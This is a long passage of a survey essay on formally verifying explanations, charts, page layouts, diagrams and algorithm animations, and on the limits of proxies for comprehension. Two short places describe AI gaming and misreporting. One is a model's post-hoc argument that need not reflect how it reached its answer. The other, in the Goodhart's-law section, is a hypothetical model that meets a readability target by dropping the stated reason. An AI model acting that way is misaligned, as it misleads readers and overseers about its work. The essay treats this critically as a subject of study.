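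The impossibility result therefore matters little for everyday checking. The examples from Navier–Stokes are more useful evidence because they don't depend on it. They show that to find out whether a written proof is right, a reader has to compare it with the formal proof step by step or check it in the ordinary way.

If the formal statement matches the intended claim and the kernel is sound, the theorem holds even if every paragraph of the accompanying paper is wrong, because the kernel never uses the prose. That isn't enough for many readers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked, but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority, since readers haven't convinced themselves by testing the argument.

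### What the program or model really does

For an ordinary program, a sentence about behaviour can become a postcondition. If an explanation says that invoices without a due date go to the end of the list, the formal version is

for all positions i < j, if result[i] has no due date, then result[j] has no due date

A verifier can try to prove this about the actual function. If it succeeds, that sentence has the same kind of guarantee as the code, provided the formula is a faithful translation. This is the most promising use of proof for explanations of software, since much of what a programmer wants to know is what a function does in particular cases. Such proofs don't cover sentences about purpose, such as "this makes overdue invoices easier to spot".

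An explanation of why a language model gave an answer is much harder to check. VeriCoT can show that the argument about Charlie is valid, but the model may have reached its answer some other way and produced the argument afterwards. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

Researchers in formal explainability avoid the model's own account and prove statements about its inputs and outputs. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features are. For a model f and an input v, a set S of features qualifies if

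for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Usually the set must also be minimal, so that it stops working if anyone removes a feature.

Suppose a lender's model checks whether an applicant has a steady income, owns a home, and has a guarantor. It approves anyone who has a steady income and at least one of the other two. An applicant with an income and a home but no guarantor gets a loan. Income and home together are an abductive explanation for the approval, because the model approves anyone who has both, with or without a guarantor. Income alone is not, because the model rejects an applicant who has an income but neither a home nor a guarantor. If the lender told the approved applicant "we approved you because of your steady income", a solver could refute that explanation with the rejected applicant as a counterexample.

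If the applicant also had a guarantor, there would be two minimal explanations, income with home and income with guarantor. Both are correct, so proving that one of them determines the output doesn't show that it is the only reason. The definition also doesn't cover how the model computes its answer.

The method becomes difficult when there are many features. If 20 words of a prompt can vary and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, there are 10<sup>100</sup> inputs to cover. A set of words that kept a language model's answer the same however the other words changed might have to include nearly the whole prompt, which would explain very little.

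Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test explanations of what happens inside a model. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest number in a short list. They then wrote programs that calculate a provable lower limit on a model's accuracy:

accuracy of the model ≥ V(weights, explanation)

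The simplest proof runs the model on every list and doesn't use the explanation. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Suppose somebody has worked out that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. A proof can use this to check how much more weight the model gives each number than each smaller one, which involves only a few thousand pairs. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof still can't overstate the model's accuracy, but the minimum accuracy it establishes will be low.

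This makes the quality of an explanation measurable, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof, a higher limit, or both. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this and used the limits to grade how faithful their own explanations were. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test causal explanations of how a model works, whichever method produced them, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

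The models in the original experiments had a single layer and lacked components that larger language models contain. Even so, the explanation did not account for small irregularities in the weights, which followed no pattern anyone could describe. A proof must allow for the worst case for each irregularity, and together these worst cases push the guaranteed accuracy far below the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may need estimates of typical behaviour instead, which would give up the guarantee that made the method attractive.

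## What can be specified about a chart, diagram, animation or page?

Every chart, diagram or web page on a screen is the output of a program. Before anything appears, the program computes a list of rectangles, lines and pieces of text, each with a position, a size and a colour. A specification can refer to these values just as it can refer to the result of a sorting function. The hard part is expressing in geometry what the picture is supposed to convey.

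### A bar chart with a theorem

People read a bar chart by comparing lengths, so a bar twice as tall as its neighbour should stand for a value twice as large. If vᵢ is a value and hᵢ is the height of its bar, the specification is

hᵢ = k × vᵢ, where k > 0 and k is the same for every bar

The constant k cancels when a reader compares two bars, so for any vⱼ other than 0,

hᵢ / hⱼ = (k × vᵢ) / (k × vⱼ) = vᵢ / vⱼ

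A Dafny method that calculates the heights could look like this:

```
method Heights(values: seq<real>, k: real) returns (h: seq<real>)
  requires k > 0.0
  ensures |h| == |values|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |values| ==> h[i] == k * values[i]
{
  h := [];
  for i := 0 to |values|
    invariant |h| == i
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> h[j] == k * values[j]
  {
    h := h + [k * values[i]];
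  }
}
```

Before the loop there are no heights, so both invariants hold. Each iteration adds one height, k times the next value, and doesn't change the earlier ones, so the invariants still hold. After the last iteration, i equals the number of values and the invariants become the postconditions. With k = 3 pixels per unit, the values 80 and 100 get bars of 240 and 300 pixels, so the bar heights have the same ratio as the values, 0.8.

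Many charts start the axis above zero. If it starts at b, the heights are

hᵢ = k × (vᵢ − b)

and the proof fails. Take the values 50 and 55 with an axis that starts at 45. The bars have heights 5k and 10k, so a value 10 percent larger gets a bar twice as tall. Other numbers don't help. The bars have the same ratio as the values only if (vᵢ − b) × vⱼ = (vⱼ − b) × vᵢ, which simplifies to b × vᵢ = b × vⱼ. So either b is 0 or the two values are equal.

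Differences in h are still proportional to differences in v for any b, since hᵢ − hⱼ = k × (vᵢ − vⱼ). For some data this is all a reader needs. Ratios of Celsius temperatures, for example, have no meaning because they change with the unit. 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F. Somebody has to decide whether ratios of the charted values are meaningful before choosing the specification.

The theorem about heights would also hold for a chart with the wrong name under each bar. Ruling that out requires another formula, labelᵢ = nameᵢ. A further formula, xᵢ + width ≤ xᵢ₊₁, where xᵢ is the left edge of bar i, prevents the bars from overlapping.

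### Changes in the data and changes in the picture

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, propose a single equation for charts of every kind:

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

Here α is a change to the data and ω is a change to the picture. The functions r₁ and r₂ are ways of storing the data in a computer, and v draws the stored data. Changing the data and then drawing it must give the same picture as drawing it and then changing the picture.

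Suppose the data change α doubles every value in a bar chart. If the axis starts at zero, the visual change ω doubles the height of every bar. If the axis starts at 45, the values 50 and 55 become 100 and 110, and the bar heights go from 5k and 10k to 55k and 65k, where k is the height of one unit. The equation still has a solution, in which ω doubles each height and then adds 45k. But that is a different kind of change from the doubling in the data, and Kindlmann and Scheidegger want the two to match.

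Three principles follow from the equation, and the ways a chart can break them have names. One principle is that a chart should not change when only the way its data is stored changes. A chart that breaks this rule has a "hallucinator". An ordinary bar chart breaks it, because the bars need some order and the data may not have one. The Dafny method draws bars in whatever order it receives the values. Sorting the values first would fix this, except where two are equal. Using a scatterplot instead would also fix it.

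A "confuser" is a change in the data that does not change the picture. With k = 0.1 pixels per unit and heights rounded to whole pixels, the values 101 and 104 both get 10-pixel bars. The remaining principle requires important changes in the data to match noticeable changes in the picture. In one of their examples, the arrows in a network put its nodes in order. Adding a few arrows without changing this order makes a common layout method rearrange the whole drawing, while a layout that places each node by its rank barely changes.

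These conditions compare two pictures, much as the constant-time property compares two runs of a program. A verifier could prove some of them for a particular drawing function, such as the condition that reordering the input never changes the output. Kindlmann and Scheidegger intend the equation mainly as a guide for designers. They also want it to cover what a viewer perceives, which is much harder to put into a formula than what the program draws.

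### Mistakes in the chart's description

To draw a chart, most programs pass a description of it to a library such as Vega, which calculates the rectangles and draws them. *Formal Semantics and Type System for Vega Data Transformations* (Petrlíková and Petricek, 2026) shows how easily such a chart can go wrong. Its example groups a list of books by subject and calculates `avg_words` and `book_count` for each group. If the chart's author then mistypes `avg_words` as `avgwords`, Vega divides a missing value by 100 and displays an empty chart with a warning about an "infinite extent".

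A different mistake produces a chart that looks fine. Suppose the author adds a filter after the grouping to keep only books that aren't in English. The chart still counts every book because the grouped data no longer has a `language` field. JavaScript treats a missing value as different from "en", so every group passes the filter.

Both mistakes refer to a field that doesn't exist at that point. Petrlíková and Petricek's type system keeps track of the fields after each step:

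- Before grouping: classification, words, language
- After grouping: classification, avg_words, book_count

The checker rejects a description that refers to `language` after the grouping, because that reference has no type. A proof shows that a description that passes never causes such an error, provided the input data has the expected form. The proof covers a simplified language with four kinds of transformation, while Vega has 51. It also covers only the data, so a bar chart whose axis starts at 45 would pass.

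For design mistakes, Petrlíková and Petricek point to linters, which flag misleading charts by rules of thumb, and to Draco, a system that uses high-level constraints to leave designers less room for error. A natural constraint would be "The axis of a bar chart must include zero", which a program can check from the description without drawing the chart. But the rule doesn't suit every kind of data, as the temperatures show.

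### Page layout at every window size

A browser lays out a web page anew for each window and font size, so a designer who checks four or five layouts can miss the one where the menu covers the text. *Verifying That Web Pages Have Accessible Layout* (Panchekha, Geller and colleagues, 2018) presents VizAssert, a tool that proves layout rules for every combination of window and font size within a chosen range.

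One of their rules is about headings. A blind reader's software announces the level of each heading, from 1 for the most important to 6, while a sighted reader judges importance by size. To keep the two in agreement, a page must satisfy

for all headings a and b, if level(a) < level(b), then height(a) > height(b)

VizAssert turns the page and the browser's layout rules into a formula in which the window's width and height and the default font size are unknowns. The solver Z3 then either proves that the page meets a requirement across the whole range of window and font sizes or returns a combination that breaks it. On a page about car racing, Z3 found that in a window of 1,856 by 800 pixels with 16-pixel text, the section titles were 14 pixels tall and the lower-level headings beneath them were 16, and a one-line change fixed the problem.

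The layout rules were the hardest part. The standard for CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, describes some of them using sets of any size, such as everything on a line of text. Solvers handle such sets badly, so Panchekha and colleagues replaced each one with a short summary that gives the same answer. For a line of text, they track the greatest height above the baseline and the greatest depth below it so far. The line's height is the sum of the two.

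The tests covered windows 1,024 to 1,920 pixels wide and 800 to 1,080 pixels high, with default fonts of 16 to 32 pixels. Counting whole pixels only, that is about 4.3 million combinations. There were 502 checks in all: eight general rules on each of 62 professionally designed pages, plus six rules for individual pages.

| Result | Checks |
|---|---|
| The rule holds throughout the range | 414 |
| Real violation | 64 |
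| False alarm | 13 |
| No answer within 30 minutes | 11 |

Thirteen of the successful proofs were vacuous. They showed that text meant only for screen readers stays off the visible screen, but those pages had no such text. One false alarm reported an overlap between the word "SALE" and the date below it. Their text boxes overlap because each leaves room for letters with tails, such as q, but "SALE" has no such letters, so the visible text doesn't touch.

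The 62 pages were the ones, out of 100 recent templates, that used only features VizAssert supports. VizAssert can't handle JavaScript, and it has trouble with large pages because it works on a whole page at once. *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout* introduces Troika, a proof assistant that lets a developer split a page into parts and verify them separately.

The tested range also leaves out phones, which have much narrower screens. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) suggests that this is a serious gap for pages written by models. It examined generated pages that break in some environments and found that 88.3 percent of the incompatible cases affected the layout of the whole page. In some of them, the page shrank to fit the screen until the text was too small to read.

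### What a geometric diagram proves

In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) argue that Euclid's proofs use diagrams according to strict rules, and they turn those rules into a formal system called E. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had come to see the reliance on diagrams as a lack of rigour. The paper starts from Ken Manders's observation that Euclid reads a fact off the diagram only if a slightly inaccurate drawing would still show it, such as which of three points on a line is in the middle. Euclid states other facts, such as the equality of two lengths, in the text.

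Even a robust fact may be an accident of the drawing. In an example from the paper, a line passes through points a and b, and points c and d lie on opposite sides of it. A second line joins c and d and crosses the first at e. The natural way to draw this puts e between c and d and also between a and b. Point e must be between c and d, because they are on opposite sides of the first line, but it need not be between a and b. If a is at (0, 0), b at (1, 0), c at (5, 1) and d at (5, −1), the lines cross at (5, 0), which is outside the segment from a to b.

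For this reason E contains no pictures. Its "diagram" is a list of facts that the construction guarantees, with rules for deriving more. Avigad and colleagues prove that the system is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass constructions, so it derives exactly the facts of the relevant kind that are true of all such constructions.

LeanEuclid implemented E in Lean and relied on external SMT solvers to prove the "obvious" facts about diagrams. *Euclean* (2026) criticises this for hiding steps of the proof, and states geometry problems using Lean's ordinary mathematics library. *MechGeo* (2026) also uses that library. External algebra software searches for a proof, and Lean checks every certificate the software returns.

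All these systems prove theorems of geometry. Checking one drawing is much easier, because a finished drawing has no inputs. If a program puts A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), the dot product of AB and AC is 4 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, so the angle at A is a right angle. This calculation covers the only case, whereas for a program that takes inputs it would be a single test.

Such a check can still miss an accidental feature. Suppose the problem is about any triangle, and the program draws one with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). The drawing meets every stated condition, but two of its sides are equal, and a student may think the problem requires this. To catch this, the checker would also have to look for facts that hold in the drawing but don't follow from the problem.

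### An animation has to follow the program

An animation of a sorting algorithm is supposed to show what the program does while it runs. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the real run, and f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on the frames. The requirement is that each frame shows some state of the run, in the right order:

for every frame j, fⱼ = draw(s<sub>g(j)</sub>), where g(0) ≤ g(1) ≤ g(2) and so on

The function g picks the state that each frame shows. Computer scientists call this kind of claim a refinement. CompCert's theorem has the same form, since the compiled program may do only what the source program could do.

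Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are out of order, sorts the list 3, 1, 2 in two swaps:

3 1 2 → 1 3 2 → 1 2 3

A model might produce this instead:

3 1 2 → 2 1 3 → 1 2 3

This animation starts and ends correctly, and every step is a swap, but bubble sort never reaches 2 1 3 on this input. A test that checks only the last frame would pass, but a student would learn the wrong algorithm.

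The refinement formula is too weak by itself, because an animation that shows only the starting list satisfies it. Whoever writes the formula would also have to require that every swap appear, and decide which program states the animation should show. A swap often takes three assignments in the code, and partway through the first swap the list is 1 1 2, which would only confuse a viewer. A bar that slides across the screen passes through positions that match no state of the program, so the formula should apply only to the frames between movements.

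*ALGOGEN* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a structure close to this one but doesn't prove anything about it. A model writes a Python program that runs the algorithm and records each change in a fixed format. A validator checks the record, and an ordinary program turns it into a video. If that program is correct, the frames match the record. Whether the record matches the algorithm depends on the model's Python code.

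The validator checks that each entry has the right types and refers to things that exist. The false step from 3 1 2 to 2 1 3 would presumably pass, since it is a well-formed swap of two existing elements. Liao and colleagues prove that joining three of their records gives the same result however one groups them, but this is true of any sequences.

They report 99.8 percent success, against 82.5 percent for a model that writes the animation code directly. The comparison is uneven because their figure counts valid records and the other counts finished videos. To assess whether the algorithm was correct, they had a language model read the code and score it. The average score was 99.2 percent for their basic system and 87.0 percent for the direct approach. Comparing a record step by step with one from a trusted implementation, on many inputs, would give much firmer evidence, and the format makes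 this possible. Better still, a tool could insert the recording instructions into the actual function by fixed rules, so that no model has to rewrite the algorithm.

### How researchers check generated visuals

Researchers mostly check model-generated visuals with rules, tests or a second model, and rarely with proof. Comparing the generated code with a reference program doesn't work well for charts because many different programs can draw the same chart, as *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out. *Chart Specification* (2026) instead compares structured descriptions that list properties such as the chart type, the data series and the range of each axis. This comparison would expose an axis that starts at 45 if the reference axis starts at zero. But it needs a reference chart, which a user asking for a new chart doesn't have.

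*AesCode* (2026) opens the generated page in a real browser and uses fixed rules to check whether the required text is visible, how much spills over the edge, and whether the series in each chart match the required data. Every uncaught JavaScript error multiplies one of the scores by about 0.67. These checks are exact where they apply, but they test only the rendering the tool produced.

The same goes for the accessibility checker in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026), which looks for faults such as faint text and tiny buttons after a model has edited a page. On 42 test pages, it found all 57 faults and raised no false alarms on the 12 pages without any. The researchers had planted the faults, choosing kinds that the checker looks for, so real pages will probably be harder. Their repair tool then accepts a model's edit only if the results of these checks don't get worse. VizAssert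 gives a stronger guarantee for the pages it can handle, but a checker that reads the browser's output also works on features that nobody has formalised.

Other projects have a model inspect the image. In *MM-WebAgent* (2026), a model receives the request, the code and a screenshot, and deducts 0.5 for each missing major element and 0.3 for each minor one. The deductions are precise, but identifying what is missing still depends on the model's judgment. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) combines calculated statistics with a model's reading of the chart. The paper acknowledges that the chart may show the wrong subset of the data or use the wrong scale, and that the model may misread it. When the chart's data series are available as numbers, as they are for AesCode, comparing them directly is more reliable than having a model read them off an image.

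For geometry, *GeoBuildBench* (2026) runs a model-written drawing program and checks the result for the required objects and relations. *GeoLoom* (2025) has a model translate the problem into a formal description, uses a solver to find coordinates, and measures how far the lengths and angles are off. It reports that systems that generate the image directly often violate the problem's conditions.

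Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Is Not Drawing*, asked five models to write drawing code for 954 olympiad problems. Only 36 percent of the programs ran, and when GPT-5.4-mini scored the diagrams for similarity to a person's, no model averaged above 53.2 out of 100. The models whose code ran most often didn't draw the best diagrams. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code ran about 59 percent of the time, but its diagrams scored below average. Most of the five were smaller models and each had one attempt per problem, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do with error messages to work from. A judge that compares pictures may also mark down a correct diagram because its layout is different. Calculating whether the required lines meet and the required angles are equal would avoid that problem.

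### From coordinates to pixels

A proof about drawing code extends only to the coordinates the code produces. The graphics software, browser and screen that display them are part of the trusted base.

Fonts are a common problem because a label's width depends on the exact letter shapes. If the intended font is missing, the browser substitutes another, and two labels that provably don't overlap in the intended font may overlap in the substitute.

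Browsers also make mistakes. Panchekha and colleagues tested their formal version of the layout rules on 1,006 official tests for browser developers. It handled 915 correctly, and the rest used features it doesn't support. Firefox displayed the page incorrectly in five of the 915. Firefox also rounds some positions, so the researchers accepted differences of up to a sixth of a pixel. A theorem about the official rules can therefore be true even if the page looks slightly or clearly different in Firefox.

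Verifying a whole browser would be a huge project, so the practical way to check what it draws is to measure a screenshot. Suppose the bars for 80 and 100 are 240 and 300 pixels tall. If rounding changed each height by at most half a pixel, the ratio before rounding was between 239.5/300.5 and 240.5/299.5, or about 0.797 and 0.803, which fits the true ratio of 0.8. For bars one and two pixels tall, the same calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 1.

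## What about visuals and explanations cannot be formally specified?

A chart can pass every check described so far and still leave a reader with a false belief. Those checks confirm that the bars are proportional to the values, each label belongs to its bar, nothing overlaps, and a screenshot matches the calculated positions. A valid argument or a true comparison can also mislead a reader.

*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a Twitter post that compares US COVID-19 cases from early July to mid-August 2020, before there were vaccines, with cases in the same weeks of 2021. Cases were higher in August 2021, and the poster concluded that vaccination had failed. The curves are accurate, but the chart leaves out the sharp fall in cases during the first half of 2021, when the vaccination campaign began.

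A proof can be correct and still omit the idea. The first n odd numbers add up to a square:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². One proof checks the case n = 1 and then notes that adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². This proof is complete, but a reader may have no idea why squares appear. Another explanation starts with an n × n square of dots and adds a row of n, a column of n and one dot in the corner. These 2n + 1 dots complete the next larger square. Both explanations would become the same induction in Lean, so we couldn't use the formal proof to tell which one shows why squares appear.

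An analogy can lead readers to a false conclusion even when the intended comparison is accurate. A hash table stores each item at a position calculated from its key, and a model might compare it to a cloakroom, where the number on a ticket leads straight to the right hook. The intended comparison holds, since finding an item rarely involves searching through the others. But every cloakroom ticket has its own hook, so a reader may conclude that two keys never lead to the same position. They sometimes do, and an attacker who picks many such keys can make some hash tables extremely slow. A verifier that checked every sentence of the explanation would find no error, because the explanation never states the false conclusion.

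### Accurate charts with the wrong message

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) calls a chart a mirage if a quick reading supports some message but a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis casts serious doubt on it. In one example, which uses a public dataset of energy use by country, a chart of yearly totals shows a steep drop in 2012, while a chart of yearly means shows a steep rise. Neither change happened. Most countries had no figure for 2012, and those that did were wealthy countries that use a lot of energy.

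Suppose two poor countries use 10 units each and two rich ones use 40 each, so the total is 100 and the mean is 25. If the next year's table omits the poor countries, the total falls to 80 and the mean rises to 40, although no country's use has changed. A verifier could still correctly prove that one line shows the sum of the records and the other shows their mean.

McNutt and colleagues also show that starting an axis at zero can hide a trend. On such an axis, the men's 100-metre world record seems to have hardly changed in a century, while a narrower axis shows steady improvement. Which chart is better depends on whether a one-second improvement matters in sprinting.

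Software can find some mirages. McNutt and colleagues change the data or the chart in a way that shouldn't affect the message, redraw the chart, and check whether the message changes. One of their tests makes 100 new charts from random samples of the records behind each bar and counts how often the bars keep their order. If one bar was taller than another only because of a single extreme record, the order will often change. In a simulation with 600 datasets, the tests generally reacted more strongly as the researchers made the flaws in the data worse.

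Such tests can't reveal data that nobody collected. Crime maps usually come from emergency calls and police reports, which often exclude white-collar crime. A map that includes it shows crime as worst in different parts of a city. Resampling the reported crimes won't produce the missing ones. McNutt and colleagues write that some mirages "may never be amenable to testing or verification".

Misleading but accurate charts seem to be common. Lisnic and colleagues examined 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. In 1,539 of them, the author used the chart to argue for or against something, and 84 percent of these arguments contained an error of reasoning, such as a selective choice of data or an unsupported claim about causes. Design faults such as truncated or double axes appeared in 11 percent of the posts with reasoning errors and 13 percent of the others. Only ten posts misread the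 chart itself. (The researchers could count a misreading only if the text of the post revealed it, and all the posts concern one topic on one platform.)

Collections of charts that people have complained about are very different. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found 74 types of problem in more than 1,000 charts reputed to be misleading. By Lisnic and colleagues' count, 57 percent of those charts had faults of design or perception, and only 7 percent were accurately drawn charts with a misleading message. People presumably report charts that look wrong to them, so these collections contain few that look fine. Researchers also tend to build detectors for faults in how a chart is drawn. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) labelled 2,604 real charts with 12 kinds of broken design rule and found that detecting them automatically was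 still very hard. Even a perfect detector for those 12 rules would not flag the chart about vaccination.

### Why these properties have no formula

Some words have no agreed definition. Lisnic and colleagues had four people rate 400 of the posts on a five-point scale from "not at all deceptive" to "extremely deceptive", and measured their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

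When Lisnic and colleagues had raters score how deceptive charts were, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.243. The raters disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by rating at random. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised alpha to 0.351, but Krippendorff recommends discarding ratings with an alpha below 0.667. The raters had looked at different features of the charts, and their opinions about the pandemic had influenced them. A team can pick a definition, as Lisnic and colleagues did when they decided to count reasoning errors instead, and a proof could then show that a chart isn't deceptive by that definition. Someone who uses the word differently would still have no reason to accept the conclusion, and the same problem arises in proving that a chart is "clear".

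Comprehension depends on the reader, so a specification has to say which readers it covers. A theorem that every reader understands a text would almost always be false, and a theorem that at least one reader does would be useless. McNutt and colleagues give several examples for charts. Two colours chosen to separate two groups may look identical to a colour-blind reader. A badly proportioned chart can mislead someone judging a correlation but not someone looking for the highest point. A reader who has already seen another chart of the same data may interpret the new one differently as a result.

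Whether a chart is relevant and its data fairly selected depends on things outside the chart. A curve of COVID-19 deaths in Sweden, which had few restrictions, reasonably illustrates what happened in Sweden. In another of Lisnic and colleagues' examples, someone posted such a curve to argue that restrictions were unnecessary everywhere. The chart can be identical in both cases, but the second claim also depends on countries that the chart leaves out.

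Given the missing data, a program can measure some of this. Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *MithraDetective*, describe a system that calculates how well a full dataset supports a claimed trend. A simple score of this kind would be

support = (allowed comparisons for which the claim holds) / (all allowed comparisons)

Suppose the monthly values from January to June are 10, 8, 6, 4, 5 and 6, and somebody claims that they are rising. There are 15 ways to compare an earlier month with a later one, and the value rises in only three of them, so the claim's support is 0.2. If only comparisons from April onwards count, perhaps because a new policy began in April, the value rises in all three and the support is 1. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but somebody has to decide which comparisons to allow, and the dispute about fair selection is over that choice.

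In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of data to show in a chart affects readers' judgments. They captioned accurate charts of mediocre stocks, or of countries with a mediocre COVID-19 record, as showing some of the best. Participants estimated the stock's or country's actual rank on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding grey lines for other stocks or countries reduced the average error by 3.25 points for stocks and 5.3 for countries.

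In one version, ChatGPT chose the countries most similar to the one in the chart. Participants trusted this chart more than one with randomly chosen countries, but they estimated the rank less accurately than with no comparison. Comparing like with like is a reasonable principle, but it misled people here, perhaps because a mediocre country looks good beside neighbouring countries that all did badly.

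### What the proxies predict

If nobody can specify a property, a developer can specify something measurable that usually goes with it. For the visibility of text, the usual proxy is the contrast ratio:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and the darker colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21, and web accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text. A proof that all the text on a page reaches 4.5 would rule out pale grey on white in every state of the page. It wouldn't show that a particular person can read the text, since the formula doesn't account for the thinness of the letters, screen glare or the reader's eyesight. The usual check also compares each colour only with its background, so it can pass a red line and a green line that both stand out against white but look alike to a colour-blind reader.

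For sizes, psychologists often use a power law:

perceived ratio = (actual ratio)<sup>β</sup>

For lengths, the exponent β is close to 1, which is a good reason to use bars. For areas, typical estimates are around 0.7, so a circle with four times the area of another looks only 4<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2.6, times as large. A designer could give it 7.2 times the area instead and prove that, according to the formula, it looks four times as large. But a reader who judges areas accurately would see a ratio of 7.2. The specifications "areas are proportional to values" and "areas look proportional to values" contradict each other, and a proof can't determine which one to use.

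Angles are also unreliable because they change with the chart's shape. Halving a chart's height reduces a line's angle from 45 degrees to about 27. A designer can verify the angle exactly for a given chart size, but the angle alone doesn't show how steep the trend is.

Better models of perception would help only with some errors. Lisnic and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, distorted axes affected what people perceived, but the effect was limited and depended on context, especially for people who are used to data. Hardly any of the authors in their own sample had misread a chart.

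The usual proxies for readability are weaker. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Stable sorts keep equal items in their original order" and the meaningless "Original items keep equal sorts in their stable order" both have a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 8.9, because they contain the same words. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared readability scores with how easily adults read, as measured by their eye movements. Traditional formulas, commercial systems used in education and leading language models all predicted reading ease poorly. Properties of individual words that psychologists use to predict reading times did better, both for native speakers and for people reading in a second language.

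A proxy also tends to become a worse measure once a model tries to satisfy it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Equal items keep their order because the sort is stable" scores grade 6.0. A model that has to get below grade 4 could write "Equal items keep their order. The sort is stable." This version scores 3.2 but no longer gives stability as the reason.

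Asking people questions after they read something gives the most direct evidence of how well they understood it. In Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read one of 31 difficult texts, either in the original or as simplified by a language model. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the questions and found the texts somewhat easier. This is good evidence that models can make writing easier to understand, but the gain is an average, and some readers may have understood less than they would have from the original.

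Whether a test can detect a difference between explanations also depends on the kind of question it uses. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared generic explanations with a more varied set. Students in every group got more than 87 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, which left little room for a difference. On open-ended questions, students with the varied explanations did 7.74 percent better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095).

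Some researchers ask people how well they think they have understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol explain charts about how AI models reach their decisions, and tested how the explanations affected perceived understanding and perceived trust. Both measures are useful, but a fluent, wrong explanation could raise them. In the experiment with the grey lines, random comparisons raised trust about as much overall as carefully chosen ones, although in the stock charts the carefully chosen ones led to more accurate estimates.

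### Modelling the reader and the world

Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic about what people can specify. They want AI systems in safety-critical roles to come with a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. They write about harm, but the same scheme would cover explanations if the model included the people who read them.

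They want a world model mainly because without one, a verifier can relate a system's outputs only to its inputs, and people usually care about outcomes. The model can allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what a person will do, but the proof then has to cover all of them. Modest claims can therefore be proved without knowing much about the reader. Suppose a reader's β for areas may be anything from 0.6 to 1. A circle with four times the area then looks between 2.3 and 4 times as large. A verifier can prove that the larger circle looks larger to every reader in the set, but not that it looks about four times as large.

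Dalrymple and colleagues also want the uncertainty in the model to carry over into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, that is about 0.82. One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

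They acknowledge that this is difficult. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid the first difficulty, but would require a reliable way of finding out what it believes.

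Sceptics reply that we would then have to doubt the model instead, and a proof can't remove that doubt. Fetzer raised the same objection about models of machines, and people are much harder to model. Whoever builds a model to rule out misleading answers would have to know who will read an answer, what they already believe and where they might repost it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead thousands of people under the wrong caption. A perfect theory of how people think would still need facts about the particular reader, and usually nobody has them. Better AI provers don't help much with this, because the hard part is getting the model right, not finding the proof. Makers of self-driving cars have strong reasons to want a proof that their cars won't crash, and they use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with such a proof.

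The two sides partly agree. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio and see value in partial successes.

The remaining dispute is mostly over whether anyone can find a trustworthy value for ε. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could check their model of a computer against real implementations as often as they liked. Nobody can test a reader that way, because reading an explanation once changes the reader. Researchers can test many similar readers instead, but that gives an average for a group, much like the error rate of a reviewing model.

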